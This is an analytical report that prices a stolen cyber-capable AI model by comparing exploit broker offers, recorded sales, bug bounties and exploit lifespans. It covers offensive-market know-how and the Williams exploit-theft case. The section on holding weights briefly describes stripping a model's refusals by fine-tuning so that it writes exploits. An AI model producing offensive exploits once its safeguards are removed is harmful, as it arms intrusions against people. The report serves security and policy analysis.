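# Valuing a cyber-capable AI model with exploit prices and zero-day lifespans

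## Exploits, their buyers and the idea of pricing a model by what it can make

Governments break into phones, computers and networks to gather intelligence, support military operations and investigate crime. Against a well-defended target they often need an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain a capability, such as running commands on someone else's machine. Some agencies write their own exploits, and many also buy them. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which compares how the United States and China acquire exploits, describes a billion-dollar international industry that has developed over twenty years to supply them.

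AI models can now write exploits too. This became a pressing matter in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A state with its own copy of such a model could make the exploits it now buys one at a time. One way to price the model is therefore to estimate what it could make and look up what buyers pay for the same goods. Matching the goods is difficult because the trade sells several different things under one name.

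### From a flaw to a working attack

Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes an attack that could infect an iPhone running the latest version of Apple's software without the victim tapping or opening anything. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, found the attack while checking the iPhone of someone who worked for a Washington-based civil society organisation. An attacker had used the phone's messaging app to deliver Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. Citizen Lab told Apple, which issued an update and listed two separate flaws.

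A flaw, also called a bug or a vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone do what the system's designers meant to prevent. Apple did not know about these two, so no fix existed. They were therefore called zero-days, because Apple had had zero days to repair them. The exploit was the code that used the flaws. Many flaws never get an exploit because nobody finds a way to do anything worthwhile with them.

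The attackers needed more than one flaw because modern devices have several layers of defence. As Carlini and colleagues explain, a single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading a protected part of memory, which is rarely enough to take over a machine. Attackers therefore join exploits into an exploit chain, in which each step makes the next one possible. A full chain against a phone starts from something an outsider can reach, such as a message or a web page, and ends with control of the device.

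When Apple published its update, the two zero-days became N-days, which are disclosed or fixed flaws that attackers can still exploit on systems whose owners have not updated. N-days can do a great deal of damage. Carlini and colleagues point out that the fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they only need to build an exploit before people install the update.

An exploit keeps some value after it loses its secrecy, though mostly against people who are slow to update, and those are seldom the people an intelligence agency most wants to reach. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 exploits, forming five full iPhone chains, through three groups of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year, criminals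 operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Apple had fixed one of the flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google's researchers first saw the kit in use. The kit does not work on iPhones with current software.

### Four things with four prices

Most confusion about exploit prices comes from mixing up the different things a buyer can receive. Ellis's analysis of the exploit market, *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), distinguishes four things that buyers purchase.

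| What the buyer receives | What it is good for | Who typically pays |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | Repairing the software, or starting work on an exploit | Software makers |
| A single exploit | One step of an attack | Brokers, and teams that assemble chains |
| A full chain | Taking control of a hardened target | Governments and spyware firms |
| Access | A person's messages, location or files | Agencies that want the result and not the tool |

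"The price of an iPhone bug" could refer to any of the four. In 2025 Apple raised the top reward in its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, to $2 million for a full chain. A year earlier the exploit broker Crowdfense was advertising $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) interpret that figure in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* as the price of exclusive, working capability. The code might be identical in both cases. Apple pays so that it can fix the flaw, and it doesn't need the exploit to be discreet or to work every time. The broker's customer wants the flaw to stay open and nobody else to know about it. Single exploits, which teams combine into chains, rarely have a public price.

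Access is priced differently from exploits. Ellis cites the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon, which charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into, a small fraction of the price of an exploit chain. The price is lower partly because one chain can open many devices, which spreads its cost over many targets. In addition, a buyer who only wants to read somebody's email can often use a stolen password instead of an exploit. Such cheap substitutes limit what anyone will pay for a chain, except where the target is so well defended that nothing else works.

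A purchase price also leaves out maintenance. Software makers change their products constantly, and any update may accidentally break an exploit. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million exploit chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year, about a third of the purchase price. Another chain with the same purchase price might need almost no maintenance.

Pesoli and colleagues also distinguish what something costs to produce from what it sells for. In their account, production cost limits supply, but the price depends on how useful the object is to the buyer, how scarce and exclusive it is, its legal and disclosure risks, and the available substitutes. An exploit that a model writes for very little may therefore save the model's owner millions if the owner would otherwise have bought one. But a model that reports a thousand flaws has not produced a thousand exploit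 chains, so multiplying its bug count by a broker's price for a chain gives a meaningless total.

### Who buys, and what each buyer wants

Someone who finds a flaw can publish it, report it to the software's maker or sell it. The Council on Foreign Relations lists brokers, defence contractors, government agencies and criminal networks among the possible buyers. A government that acquires a zero-day then decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own use. The United States has a formal procedure for that decision, and Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that AI will find so many flaws that the procedure will have to change.

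Software makers want to find flaws so they can fix them. Intelligence agencies and armed forces want exploits that work without the target noticing, but they differ in how much they will pay for reliability and stealth. DeSombre Bernsen finds that the US system places a very high premium on accuracy, trust and stealth, which pushes it towards a small number of expensive zero-days. China's contracting is more decentralised, and it gets more out of each exploit by continuing to use it as an N-day. Ellis, drawing on the same study, says that elite Chinese teams use a flaw first and less skilled teams then take it over, often after the original attack has been detected. An exploit that one government has stopped using may therefore still be useful to another.

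Local police forces tend to buy a simpler, ready-made product that unlocks seized phones. Spyware firms such as NSO Group sell a complete service to many governments. For them an exploit chain is a capital investment whose cost they spread over all their customers, so they care a great deal about how long it lasts. DeSombre Bernsen notes that Google attributed around half of the zero-days it found in use in 2023 and 2024 to commercial vendors like these that sell to governments.

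Exploit brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Part of their service is introducing parties who do not trust each other. The goods make trust difficult. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), written by the head of a company in this trade, compares the customer to someone who says only "bring me a rock". The customer cannot inspect the exploit before paying, and it may lose its value while the two sides negotiate. After the sale, the buyer does not know how long the exploit will remain useful or whether anyone else has it, since another researcher may have found the same flaw and sold it elsewhere.

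One criminal case shows how widely valuations of the same exploits can differ. Peter Williams, the general manager of a US defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components that the firm meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. He sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen Trade Secrets to Russian Broker*. Ellis puts the sale price at about $162,000 per exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reported that Williams admitted the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. That is more than $4 million for each of the eight. Some of the gap probably reflects the weak position of anyone selling stolen goods. The rest arises because the broker was paying for code, while the employer lost the exclusivity that its customers had been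 paying for.

### Holding the weights and using the service

Most people use an advanced AI model by sending requests to the developer's computers, and never have a copy of the model. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training on huge quantities of data. Training takes enormous computing power and a good deal of private know-how, but a thief can simply copy the finished file. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, names only two other things a thief would need. One is enough computing power to run the model, which is far less than training takes. The other is the model's architecture, the design the numbers fit into, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights.

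A developer that runs its model as a service keeps some control over how people use it. It can watch for suspicious requests, train the model to refuse them and close accounts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic runs a verification programme so that it can block likely attackers more aggressively while security professionals carry on working. These controls can fail. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders was using Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. As far as was reported, the outsiders could use the model but did not have a copy of its weights, and a developer that discovers such a group can shut it out.

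A state that holds a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, where nobody can cut off its access and the developer cannot see how it is used. If the model refuses to write an exploit, the state can train it to comply. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that adversaries can remove the safeguards from openly released models by fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training that takes far less money and skill than building a new model. The same method would work on stolen weights.

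Another reason privacy matters to this buyer is that a zero-day's value depends on few people knowing about it. A state that found one through a foreign company's service would have shown it to that company. d'Antoine asks whether an exploit is still useful if an adversary owns the tools that found it. An exploit found with privately held weights avoids this problem, so it should be worth more than the same exploit found with a rented model.

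The thief does have to supply the chips and engineers that the developer used to provide, and it gets no later versions. It also needs people who can choose targets, test what the model produces and carry out the operation. Ellis expects AI to favour experts on the hardest targets, where a skilled team with a model beats a model working alone. If that is right, the stolen model is worth more to a state that already has a strong hacking programme than to one that hopes to use the model instead of building a programme.

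### The valuation in words

The value of the model's weights to a state is the number of usable exploits the model yields while it stays ahead of the alternatives, times what each exploit is worth to that state, minus the cost of running the model and using its output.

A usable exploit is reliable and discreet enough for a real operation against a target the buyer cares about. Researchers often stop at a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real and that an attacker could reach it. Cheng and colleagues stress that a proof of concept falls well short of an exploit that does harm, and that exploits for sale must be stable because an attacker may get only one attempt. There will therefore be far fewer usable exploits than flaws the model finds.

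The value of each exploit depends on what the state would otherwise have paid for an equivalent one. The best evidence is a sale price, which is what a buyer paid or contracted to pay. An offer price, the maximum a broker advertises, is easier to find but usually higher.

How long exploits last affects how many working ones the model's owner has at any one time. A model that yields ten usable exploits a year gives its owner about twenty if each lasts two years, but only about five if each lasts six months. A buyer who pays $1 million for an exploit has already factored in a guess about how long it will last, so multiplying that price by the expected lifetime would count the lifetime twice. The right use of a lifetime estimate is to adjust old prices when exploits start to fail sooner than buyers used to expect.

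The last quantity is lead time, or how long the stolen model stays better than anything else the thief could get. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if free, openly released models are only a couple of months behind the best ones, stealing the best adds little. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they expected models of Mythos Preview's standard to be widely available within six to twelve months. On that forecast, a thief in April 2026 would have had roughly a year at most to profit from the theft. Exploits made during that year could still work afterwards, but by then the thief's rivals and the people who repair software would have similar tools.

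Developers and governments want such a figure because protection is expensive and restrictive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, describes what the strictest protection might involve: isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. The study leaves each organisation to judge whether an asset justifies these measures. To do so, a developer needs some idea of what the asset is worth, especially to a thief. An intelligence service that expects to save $10 million by stealing a model has little reason to spend $50 million on the attempt, but if it expects to save $1 billion, it can afford to place staff inside the company and wait for years. Public estimates of this value are still very rough. Banerjee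 suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but also doubts that they have much financial value.

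## What brokers offer for exploits and what buyers have paid

Exploit brokers publish lists of the prices they are willing to pay, which give a fairly continuous record since 2015. There are few actual sales to check these lists against, because almost nobody publishes what they paid. The sales that are public became known mainly through leaks, court cases and a handful of news reports.

### Price lists since 2015

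The US-based broker Zerodium published the first full price chart in November 2015. It offered up to $500,000, and briefly $1 million, for an exploit chain that could take over an iPhone remotely. These figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), Ellis's compilation of about 150 prices. AI research agents gathered much of it and some of its dates are wrong, so it is most useful for finding the older source cited beside each price. It shows that Zerodium raised the iPhone maximum to $1.5 million in 2016 and $2 million in January 2019. Later in 2019, Zerodium offered $2.5 million for an Android chain, the first time an Android exploit was priced higher than an iPhone one.

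Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, started in 2018 with a budget of $10 million. A year later its budget was $15 million and it was offering up to $3 million for a full exploit chain, according to Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million*. In 2024 it doubled its budget to $30 million. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports a new top offer of $9 million, for a chain that arrives by text message and needs no action from the victim. SC Magazine's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists most of the other 2024 prices, and TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* adds those for office software and network equipment.

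| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain | $500,000 | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, full chain | $100,000 | $2.5 million | up to $5 million |
| Chrome browser | $80,000 | $500,000 | $2–3 million |
| Microsoft Word or Excel | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The maximum price for an iPhone exploit chain rose ten- to fourteen-fold in nine years, or roughly 30% a year. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* explains that newer phone defences have made exploit chains necessary, so some of the increase pays for extra work. A 2015 price is therefore a poor guide to what the same result would cost today, even after adjusting for inflation.

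The largest offer came from Operation Zero, a Russian broker founded in 2021. In September 2023 it raised its maximum for phone chains from $200,000 to $20 million, citing high demand, and said that the end user would be a country outside NATO. Zerodium was then advertising up to $2.5 million and Crowdfense up to $3 million. Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs Operation Zero, told TechCrunch that his rivals were probably paying more than their listed prices and had not updated their lists. Crowdfense more than doubled its iPhone price to $7 million the following year. The increase fits his explanation, but the new price was still far below $20 million.

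No public record shows anyone receiving $20 million for an exploit chain. Advertising a large sum brings publicity and costs a broker nothing until someone delivers the exploit. According to Ellis's compilation, Zelenyuk cut the offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the cut is uncertain because the news report it cites has a headline about a new startup offering $20 million. Operation Zero's other offers were closer to those of its competitors. SecurityWeek reported that in March 2025 Operation Zero was offering up to $4 million for a full chain against the messaging service Telegram.

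Fewer price lists are now available. Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025, when SecurityWeek found its website reduced to a single page and its social media posts deleted. The United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026. When TrendAI surveyed the market in early 2026, the main active list was still the one Crowdfense issued in 2024. That list is older than Claude Mythos Preview, so it cannot reflect any effect the model has had on prices.

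### Why network devices cost so much less than phones

Edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways, sit between an organisation's internal network and the internet. Breaking into one can give an attacker a way into everything behind it, yet exploits for them are cheap. In TrendAI's survey, Crowdfense offered $100,000 for an exploit that runs commands on a Cisco or Fortinet device, $75,000 for Juniper and $50,000 for small home routers. An iPhone exploit chain, at $5 million to $7 million, costs 50 to 70 times as much as the Cisco exploit.

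Other products fall between these extremes. Crowdfense offered $250,000 for an exploit against Microsoft's Exchange mail server and $500,000 for one against the common web servers Apache and IIS. It offered $1 million for a full chain that worked against a Windows computer without any action from the user. Nvwa, a Chinese buying programme that has since disappeared from public view, also paid much less for exploits against edge devices than for those against phones and computers.

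TrendAI considers edge exploits underpriced, because attackers have used a single one against hundreds of victims. It concludes that they suit states with limited budgets, which can afford to lose them. TrendAI sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the danger, but its account of how attackers use these devices is detailed. Its case study is Ivanti's remote-access gateway, which has about 33,000 installations worldwide and was attacked in four major campaigns within 18 months. Crowdfense lists Ivanti among its targets but does not publish a price.

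An exploit can be very useful and still sell for little if buyers can easily get one elsewhere, and flaws in edge devices may be plentiful. The low price is the right one to use when valuing a stolen model, because a state without the model could still have bought the exploit for about $100,000. Getting fifty such exploits from the model would save the state $5 million, the same as getting one iPhone chain priced at the bottom of Crowdfense's range. An estimate of the model's worth therefore depends heavily on which targets its exploits work against.

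### Recorded sales

The best-documented purchases are those of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware firm whose internal files leaked in 2015. The researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich used its emails to reconstruct its dealings with exploit sellers. The prices below come from Ellis's compilation, which draws on Tsyrklevich's analysis and news reports. They are far below the millions on the brokers' lists.

| Year | What the buyer received | Buyer | Price | How it became public |
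|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | US government contractor | $250,000 | Forbes |
| 2013–2015 | Three exploits for Adobe Flash, each non-exclusive | Hacking Team | $39,000–$45,000 each | Leaked emails |
| 2014 | Windows exploit, exclusive | Hacking Team | $95,000 | Leaked emails |
| 2014–2015 | Adobe Reader exploit, exclusive | Hacking Team | $80,500 | Leaked emails |
| 2016 | A way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C | FBI | $900,000 | The Washington Post |

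Much of the difference disappears when similar exploits are compared. Hacking Team paid $80,500 for exclusive use of an Adobe Reader exploit around the time Zerodium was offering up to $80,000 for one. It paid $95,000 for an exploit that gave a program greater privileges on Windows, while Zerodium listed that type at $50,000. Hacking Team paid about half of Zerodium's $80,000 for the Flash exploits, but it did not get exclusive use of them, and Zerodium also required a way out of the browser's protective sandbox. Hacking Team bought from brokers as well as researchers, so some of its prices included a broker's cut. Even so, these sales suggest that published prices for ordinary exploits were realistic in 2015.

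The FBI bought its exploit from Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, to get into the phone of one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The bureau already had the phone, so the exploit didn't have to reach it remotely, which is harder. The FBI still paid nearly twice Zerodium's standing offer for a remote iPhone exploit chain. The investigation was urgent and few firms could do the work, and under those conditions a final customer may pay well above what a broker offers researchers.

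The price of a bulk supply of exploits is perhaps a closer comparison for an AI model than the price of a single exploit. In 2011 the American firm Endgame was offering a package of 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. That was an asking price rather than a recorded sale, and it dates from a time when Forbes put the price of iPhone exploits at $100,000 to $250,000.

These deals became public because somebody leaked them, investigated them or chose to talk. Ellis acknowledges that the compilation is missing successful secret sales. A government that pays several million dollars for a phone chain has good reason to keep the deal secret, so the lack of a recorded sale is only weak evidence that none has happened. But without one, nobody can check the highest prices on Crowdfense's list against a known purchase.

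### Asking prices on criminal forums

Criminals advertise exploits on underground forums. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE examined the zero-day listings there from January to October 2026. Microsoft products made up 32% of the listings and the website software WordPress 15%. Phones were not among the leading targets. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026), an account of the study, reports that some deals closed in under six hours.

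According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the flaws offered for sale never received a public description. That could mean that most of them stayed secret for months or that many did not exist. Only a quarter of the sellers claimed that their exploit worked on current software, and Antipov notes that the researchers provide no independent confirmation of what the exploits could do.

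Asking prices can be unreliable. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) describes an April 2026 listing whose seller claimed to have a full exploit chain for a recent version of iOS and asked $17,000 for exclusive rights, or as little as $900 for a shared copy. Crowdfense's lowest price for an iPhone chain is about 300 times the seller's exclusive price. Anyone who really had the chain could earn far more from a broker, so the seller was probably lying or exaggerating.

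Other listings are more believable. In Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), a seller asks $80,000 for an exploit against Joomla, another system for running websites. Zerodium offered up to $100,000 for Joomla exploits in 2019. But a plausible price does not prove that the exploit worked, and neither figure comes from a confirmed sale.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

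The case of Peter Williams is the most detailed public record of what a broker agreed to pay for exploits in the 2020s. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, reports that Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined Linchpin Labs, which the US defence contractor L3Harris bought in 2018 along with Azimuth, the firm that had helped the FBI. L3Harris combined the two companies as Trenchant, where Williams became general manager in October 2024.

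By then Williams had been stealing from the company for two and a half years. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* reconstructs the sales from court documents. In April 2022 he contacted Operation Zero under the name John Taylor and signed a contract for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, followed by a separate contract for each later tool. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, so he copied it to a portable drive, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company.

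In December 2023 Williams signed a $2 million contract for one tool, which the court documents do not identify. According to the documents, the amount was consistent with a public offer the buyer had made that September. Operation Zero announced its $20 million price for phone chains that same September, so the $2 million was presumably for a smaller item on its list. This is the only known case in which a court record links a contract to a broker's advertised price.

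Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components. It had Williams supervise the person leading the internal inquiry. Williams later told another employee that the employee was under suspicion, and the company dismissed the man, who says he was a scapegoat. Williams signed another contract, worth $500,000, in June 2025, when he knew that the FBI was investigating. Agents confronted him with their evidence that August, and he confessed.

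Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, covering eight exploit components. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he must also forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and other property. The U.S. Treasury announced its sanctions on Operation Zero and Zelenyuk on the day of the sentencing.

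His contracts promised more than $4 million in total. According to the court documents, he received upfront payments worth over $1.3 million. Some news coverage treats this as his full earnings, but the documents do not give the total he collected.

The $35 million loss that Williams admitted is harder to interpret and should not be used as the price of an exploit. Prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution, but according to Zetter Zero Day, its origin is unclear. When the FBI questioned Williams, he estimated that at least two of the tools accounted for a loss of about $35 million. If the loss covered only two tools, it averaged $17.5 million per tool, about four times the average if it covered all eight. His lawyer also complained that the government had supplied a summary of the losses only the day before sentencing, too late to question it properly.

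### Was the price really $162,000 per exploit?

Ellis divides $1.3 million by eight to get about $162,000 per exploit. He then compares this with Operation Zero's $20 million offer, a ratio of about 124 to one, and calls the gap the most important data point in modern pricing analysis. If this comparison were valid, anyone using broker lists to value an AI model would be overestimating more than a hundredfold.

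The $162,000 average counts only the upfront payments. If Williams had received everything in his contracts, the average would have been more than $500,000. The three contracts with known values were all above $162,000, at about $240,000, $500,000 and $2 million. Subtracting them from the $4 million total leaves at least $1.26 million for the other five tools, or around $250,000 each.

Comparing it with $20 million worsens the problem because that offer was for a full chain that takes control of a phone. Williams sold what the Justice Department calls components, some of which may have been single steps in a chain. Nobody outside the case knows what the components did or which products they attacked, so outsiders can't say what a fair list price would have been, except for the one tool where the contract matched the offer.

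Williams was also in a poor position to bargain. He was selling anonymously and could not tell buyers where the code came from. Trenchant's own customers may already have had the same tools, in which case Operation Zero could not get exclusive use of them. A legitimate seller with a new exploit could expect better terms. The case supports a range of about $160,000 to $500,000 for an average stolen component, but applying this range to full phone chains would probably greatly undervalue them.

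The compilation also gives a general rule that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, which it attributes to a 2022 academic study by Dellago, Simpson and Woods. Too few known sales can be matched to a published offer to confirm or refute the rule, and those that can be matched do not consistently fall within the range.

### How contract terms change the price

Brokers pay their maximum price only for exploits that meet every requirement, and many exploits meet only some. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, described an early example in 2007. A US government agency offered him $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked against a particular version of the system. He eventually sold it for $50,000 without that requirement, after another agency had offered $10,000.

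Exclusive rights can double the price. On one criminal forum in 2024, a seller asked for about $60,000 for exclusive rights to a Fortinet exploit and $30,000 for a shared copy. But exclusivity is hard to enforce. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and US officials say that Operation Zero resold some of his tools to at least one unauthorised user. Buyers who suspect an exploit will be resold have reason to pay less than the full exclusive price.

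Buyers also want to test an exploit before they pay. Operation Zero released Williams's upfront payments only after confirming that the code worked. Hacking Team's emails showed considerable distrust between buyers and sellers, according to Loeb's (2016) summary of Tsyrklevich's findings. If testing shows that an exploit is unreliable, the buyer can refuse it or negotiate a lower price, but the public will still see only the original offer.

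A middleman's commission creates a smaller difference. The broker who arranged the 2012 iPhone sale took 15% of the $250,000, leaving $212,500 for the developer. In a 2019 talk, another broker, Maor Shwartz, put the commission at 15% for governments and 17% for companies. At 15%, a government pays about $118,000 for every $100,000 that reaches the researcher. These rates apply to brokers who arrange a sale for somebody else. A broker who buys an exploit outright and resells it to several customers may make a much larger profit, but no public record shows how much.

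Sellers charge separately for upkeep. In one of his contracts, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. A state that made its own exploits with a stolen model would have to maintain them itself, so the model could save it these support fees only if the model can also handle the repairs.

Staged payment is the main reason a seller may receive less than the headline price. Under the June 2025 contract, Operation Zero was to pay Williams $300,000 initially, followed by two instalments of $100,000, the last in September. His contracts generally made later payments conditional on the code continuing to work. If the software's maker fixed the flaw in July, the buyer could withhold any remaining payments. Staged payment also discourages a seller from reporting the flaw or selling it widely, since either could end the payments.

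The effect on price depends on how quickly exploits fail. Suppose that they do so at a constant yearly rate, h, known as the death rate. The chance that an exploit still works after t years is then e^(−ht), and its life expectancy is 1/h years. If the two instalments fell due after six weeks and three months, the seller's expected income in dollars would be:

300,000 + 100,000 × e^(−0.125h) + 100,000 × e^(−0.25h)

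| Life expectancy | Death rate, h | Expected income | Share of the $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | $466,000 | 93% |
| 6 months | 2 | $439,000 | 88% |
| 3 months | 4 | $397,000 | 79% |
| 1 month | 12 | $327,000 | 65% |

A seller whose exploit is expected to last a year therefore loses only about 7% of the agreed price on average. Terms like these mainly protect the buyer if the exploit fails in the first few weeks, including because the seller cheated. They do not mean that the buyer expected the exploit to last only three months. A buyer willing to pay $300,000 upfront probably expected at least some months of use, unless a few weeks of access to a particular target was worth that much. The contract puts no upper limit on the lifespan the buyer expected, because the same schedule would suit an exploit that lasted five years.

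Hacking Team used very similar terms a decade earlier. It bought one Flash exploit in 2013 with half the price upfront and the rest in two monthly payments. For another, in 2015, it paid 60% upfront and 20% a month for the next two months, the same split that Williams accepted in June 2025. Some of Williams's other contracts must have held back more, since his recorded upfront payments come to only about a third of what he was promised. Two matching contracts are thin evidence, but they don't suggest that buyers had become much more worried about early failure by mid-2025. If AI makes exploits fail sooner, buyers could pay less upfront and spread the rest over more months, and a broker could do that without changing the maximum on its price list.

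## What bug bounties pay and what that price measures

Software makers publish price lists too, and many also publish how much they have paid out, so there are far more confirmed payments for bug bounties than in the exploit trade. These payments are hard to use in valuing a stolen model, because software makers and intelligence agencies want quite different things.

### What a bounty buys

A researcher who reports a flaw in Google's Chrome browser sends an explanation and a small file that triggers the flaw. The award depends on how much the researcher proves. Under Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* as of March 2025, a flaw that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox earned up to $25,000 with basic evidence, and up to $250,000 with a demonstration that it could run the attacker's code.

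Google uses the demonstration to judge how serious the flaw is. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, a researcher can report the flaw first and send an exploit within about six weeks. Google may raise the award even if it has already fixed the flaw by then. A broker's customer would have little use for an exploit that arrives after Google has learned of the flaw and may have fixed it.

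The flaw doesn't stay secret either. Google opens most Chrome reports to the public 14 weeks after the fix, and it won't pay for flaws the researcher has passed to a broker. Nobody has to maintain the exploit afterwards. Under its Android rules, Google does consider how reliably an exploit works and whether the phone's owner could notice it. But the researcher only has to show this in a test, which is easier than running an operation against someone who may be watching for it.

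In principle a bounty sets a minimum price for an exploit, since a researcher who dislikes a broker's offer can report the flaw instead. But many researchers will accept much less from a software maker than from a broker. The Chrome team accepts that brokers may pay more, but warns that brokers are buying the researcher's silence and may use the exploit against activists and dissidents. A bounty also comes with public credit and the freedom to publish the work. A researcher who values those things may turn down a broker's offer of several times as much, so the bounty is a poor guide to what a government would pay.

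For lesser flaws, a bounty may not be a floor on what other buyers would pay. Apple pays $1,000 for some low-impact reports outside its published categories, mainly to encourage newcomers, and an intelligence agency would probably pay nothing for them. Conversely, Google pays nothing for a Chrome flaw that its own automated testing finds within 48 hours of the report, even if an attacker could have used it.

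### What Apple, Google and Microsoft pay

Apple announced higher awards in October 2025, effective that November, to attract research into the kind of exploit chain that spyware firms sell. Apple said these chains cost millions of dollars to develop.

| Attack on an Apple device | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with no action by the user | $1 million | $2 million |
| Remote, with one click by the user | $250,000 | $1 million |
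| By radio, from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| With a locked device in hand | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| From a malicious app | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Apple adds a bonus of 50% for a flaw in new features of test software, 100% for defeating Lockdown Mode (an optional setting with extra protection for people at high risk), and 150% for both. A $2 million chain that qualified for both would earn $5 million. Apple may add a further bonus for exceptional research, which is presumably why it advertises a maximum above $5 million.

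Apple pays far less for part of an exploit chain than for all of it. For an attack through its Safari browser, it pays $10,000 for running code inside the process that displays web pages. Escaping the sandbox as well raises the award to $300,000, and then controlling the kernel, the core of the operating system, raises it to $1 million. Pricing every "Safari exploit" from a model at the top award could therefore overstate their value a hundredfold.

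Few researchers earn close to the maximum. Between 2020 and October 2025, Apple paid over $35 million to more than 800 people, an average of around $44,000, though several reports earned $500,000. Google paid more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That was split among 747 researchers, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*, an average of about $23,000. Chrome accounted for $3.7 million, and Android and Google's devices for $2.9 million. The largest award was $250,000, according to CyberMaterial.

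Microsoft has paid out more than Google. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a record $20 million was shared among 562 researchers, or about $36,000 each. Both programmes are large by software industry standards, but at Crowdfense's 2024 prices, everything Google paid in 2025 would have bought only two or three iPhone exploit chains.

### Bounties compared with broker offers

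The table lists the highest bounty for each kind of target beside Crowdfense's offer. The Safari offer comes from Pesoli and colleagues. The Chrome bounty is what Google paid for a full chain in October 2026, according to *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026).

| Target | Bounty | Crowdfense, 2024 | Offer divided by bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain | $2 million | $5–7 million | 2.5–3.5 |
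| Android phone, full chain | $1.5 million | up to $5 million | 3.3 |
| Safari | $300,000–$1 million | up to $3.5 million | 3.5–12 |
| Chrome | $250,000 | $2–3 million | 8–12 |

The broker's offer is between 2.5 and 12 times the bounty. The Safari range is wide because the ratio depends on whether the broker's customer expects kernel control or only a sandbox escape. The Android ratio is probably too low because Google's $1.5 million bounty is for a chain that also defeats the Titan M2, a separate security chip in its Pixel phones, and a broker may not require that.

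Brokers pay more than Apple partly for secrecy and partly to compensate the seller for risk. Apple can verify some exploits automatically and approve the award before it has fixed the flaw, whereas brokers often pay in stages. The gap may also be smaller than it appears, because brokers often pay less than their advertised maximum. If Crowdfense paid half its maximum for an iPhone chain, the ratio of its price to Apple's would fall to between 1.25 and 1.75.

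The ratio of broker price to bounty also changes over time. Before November 2025, Apple's top award was $1 million and the iPhone ratio was 5 to 7. Apple then doubled the award, which halved the ratio but did little to change what an iPhone chain was worth to a spy agency. Applying the current iPhone ratio of about three to Chrome would value a Chrome chain at $750,000, less than half of Crowdfense's lowest offer. Where a broker's price exists for a target, it is better to start from that price and discount it.

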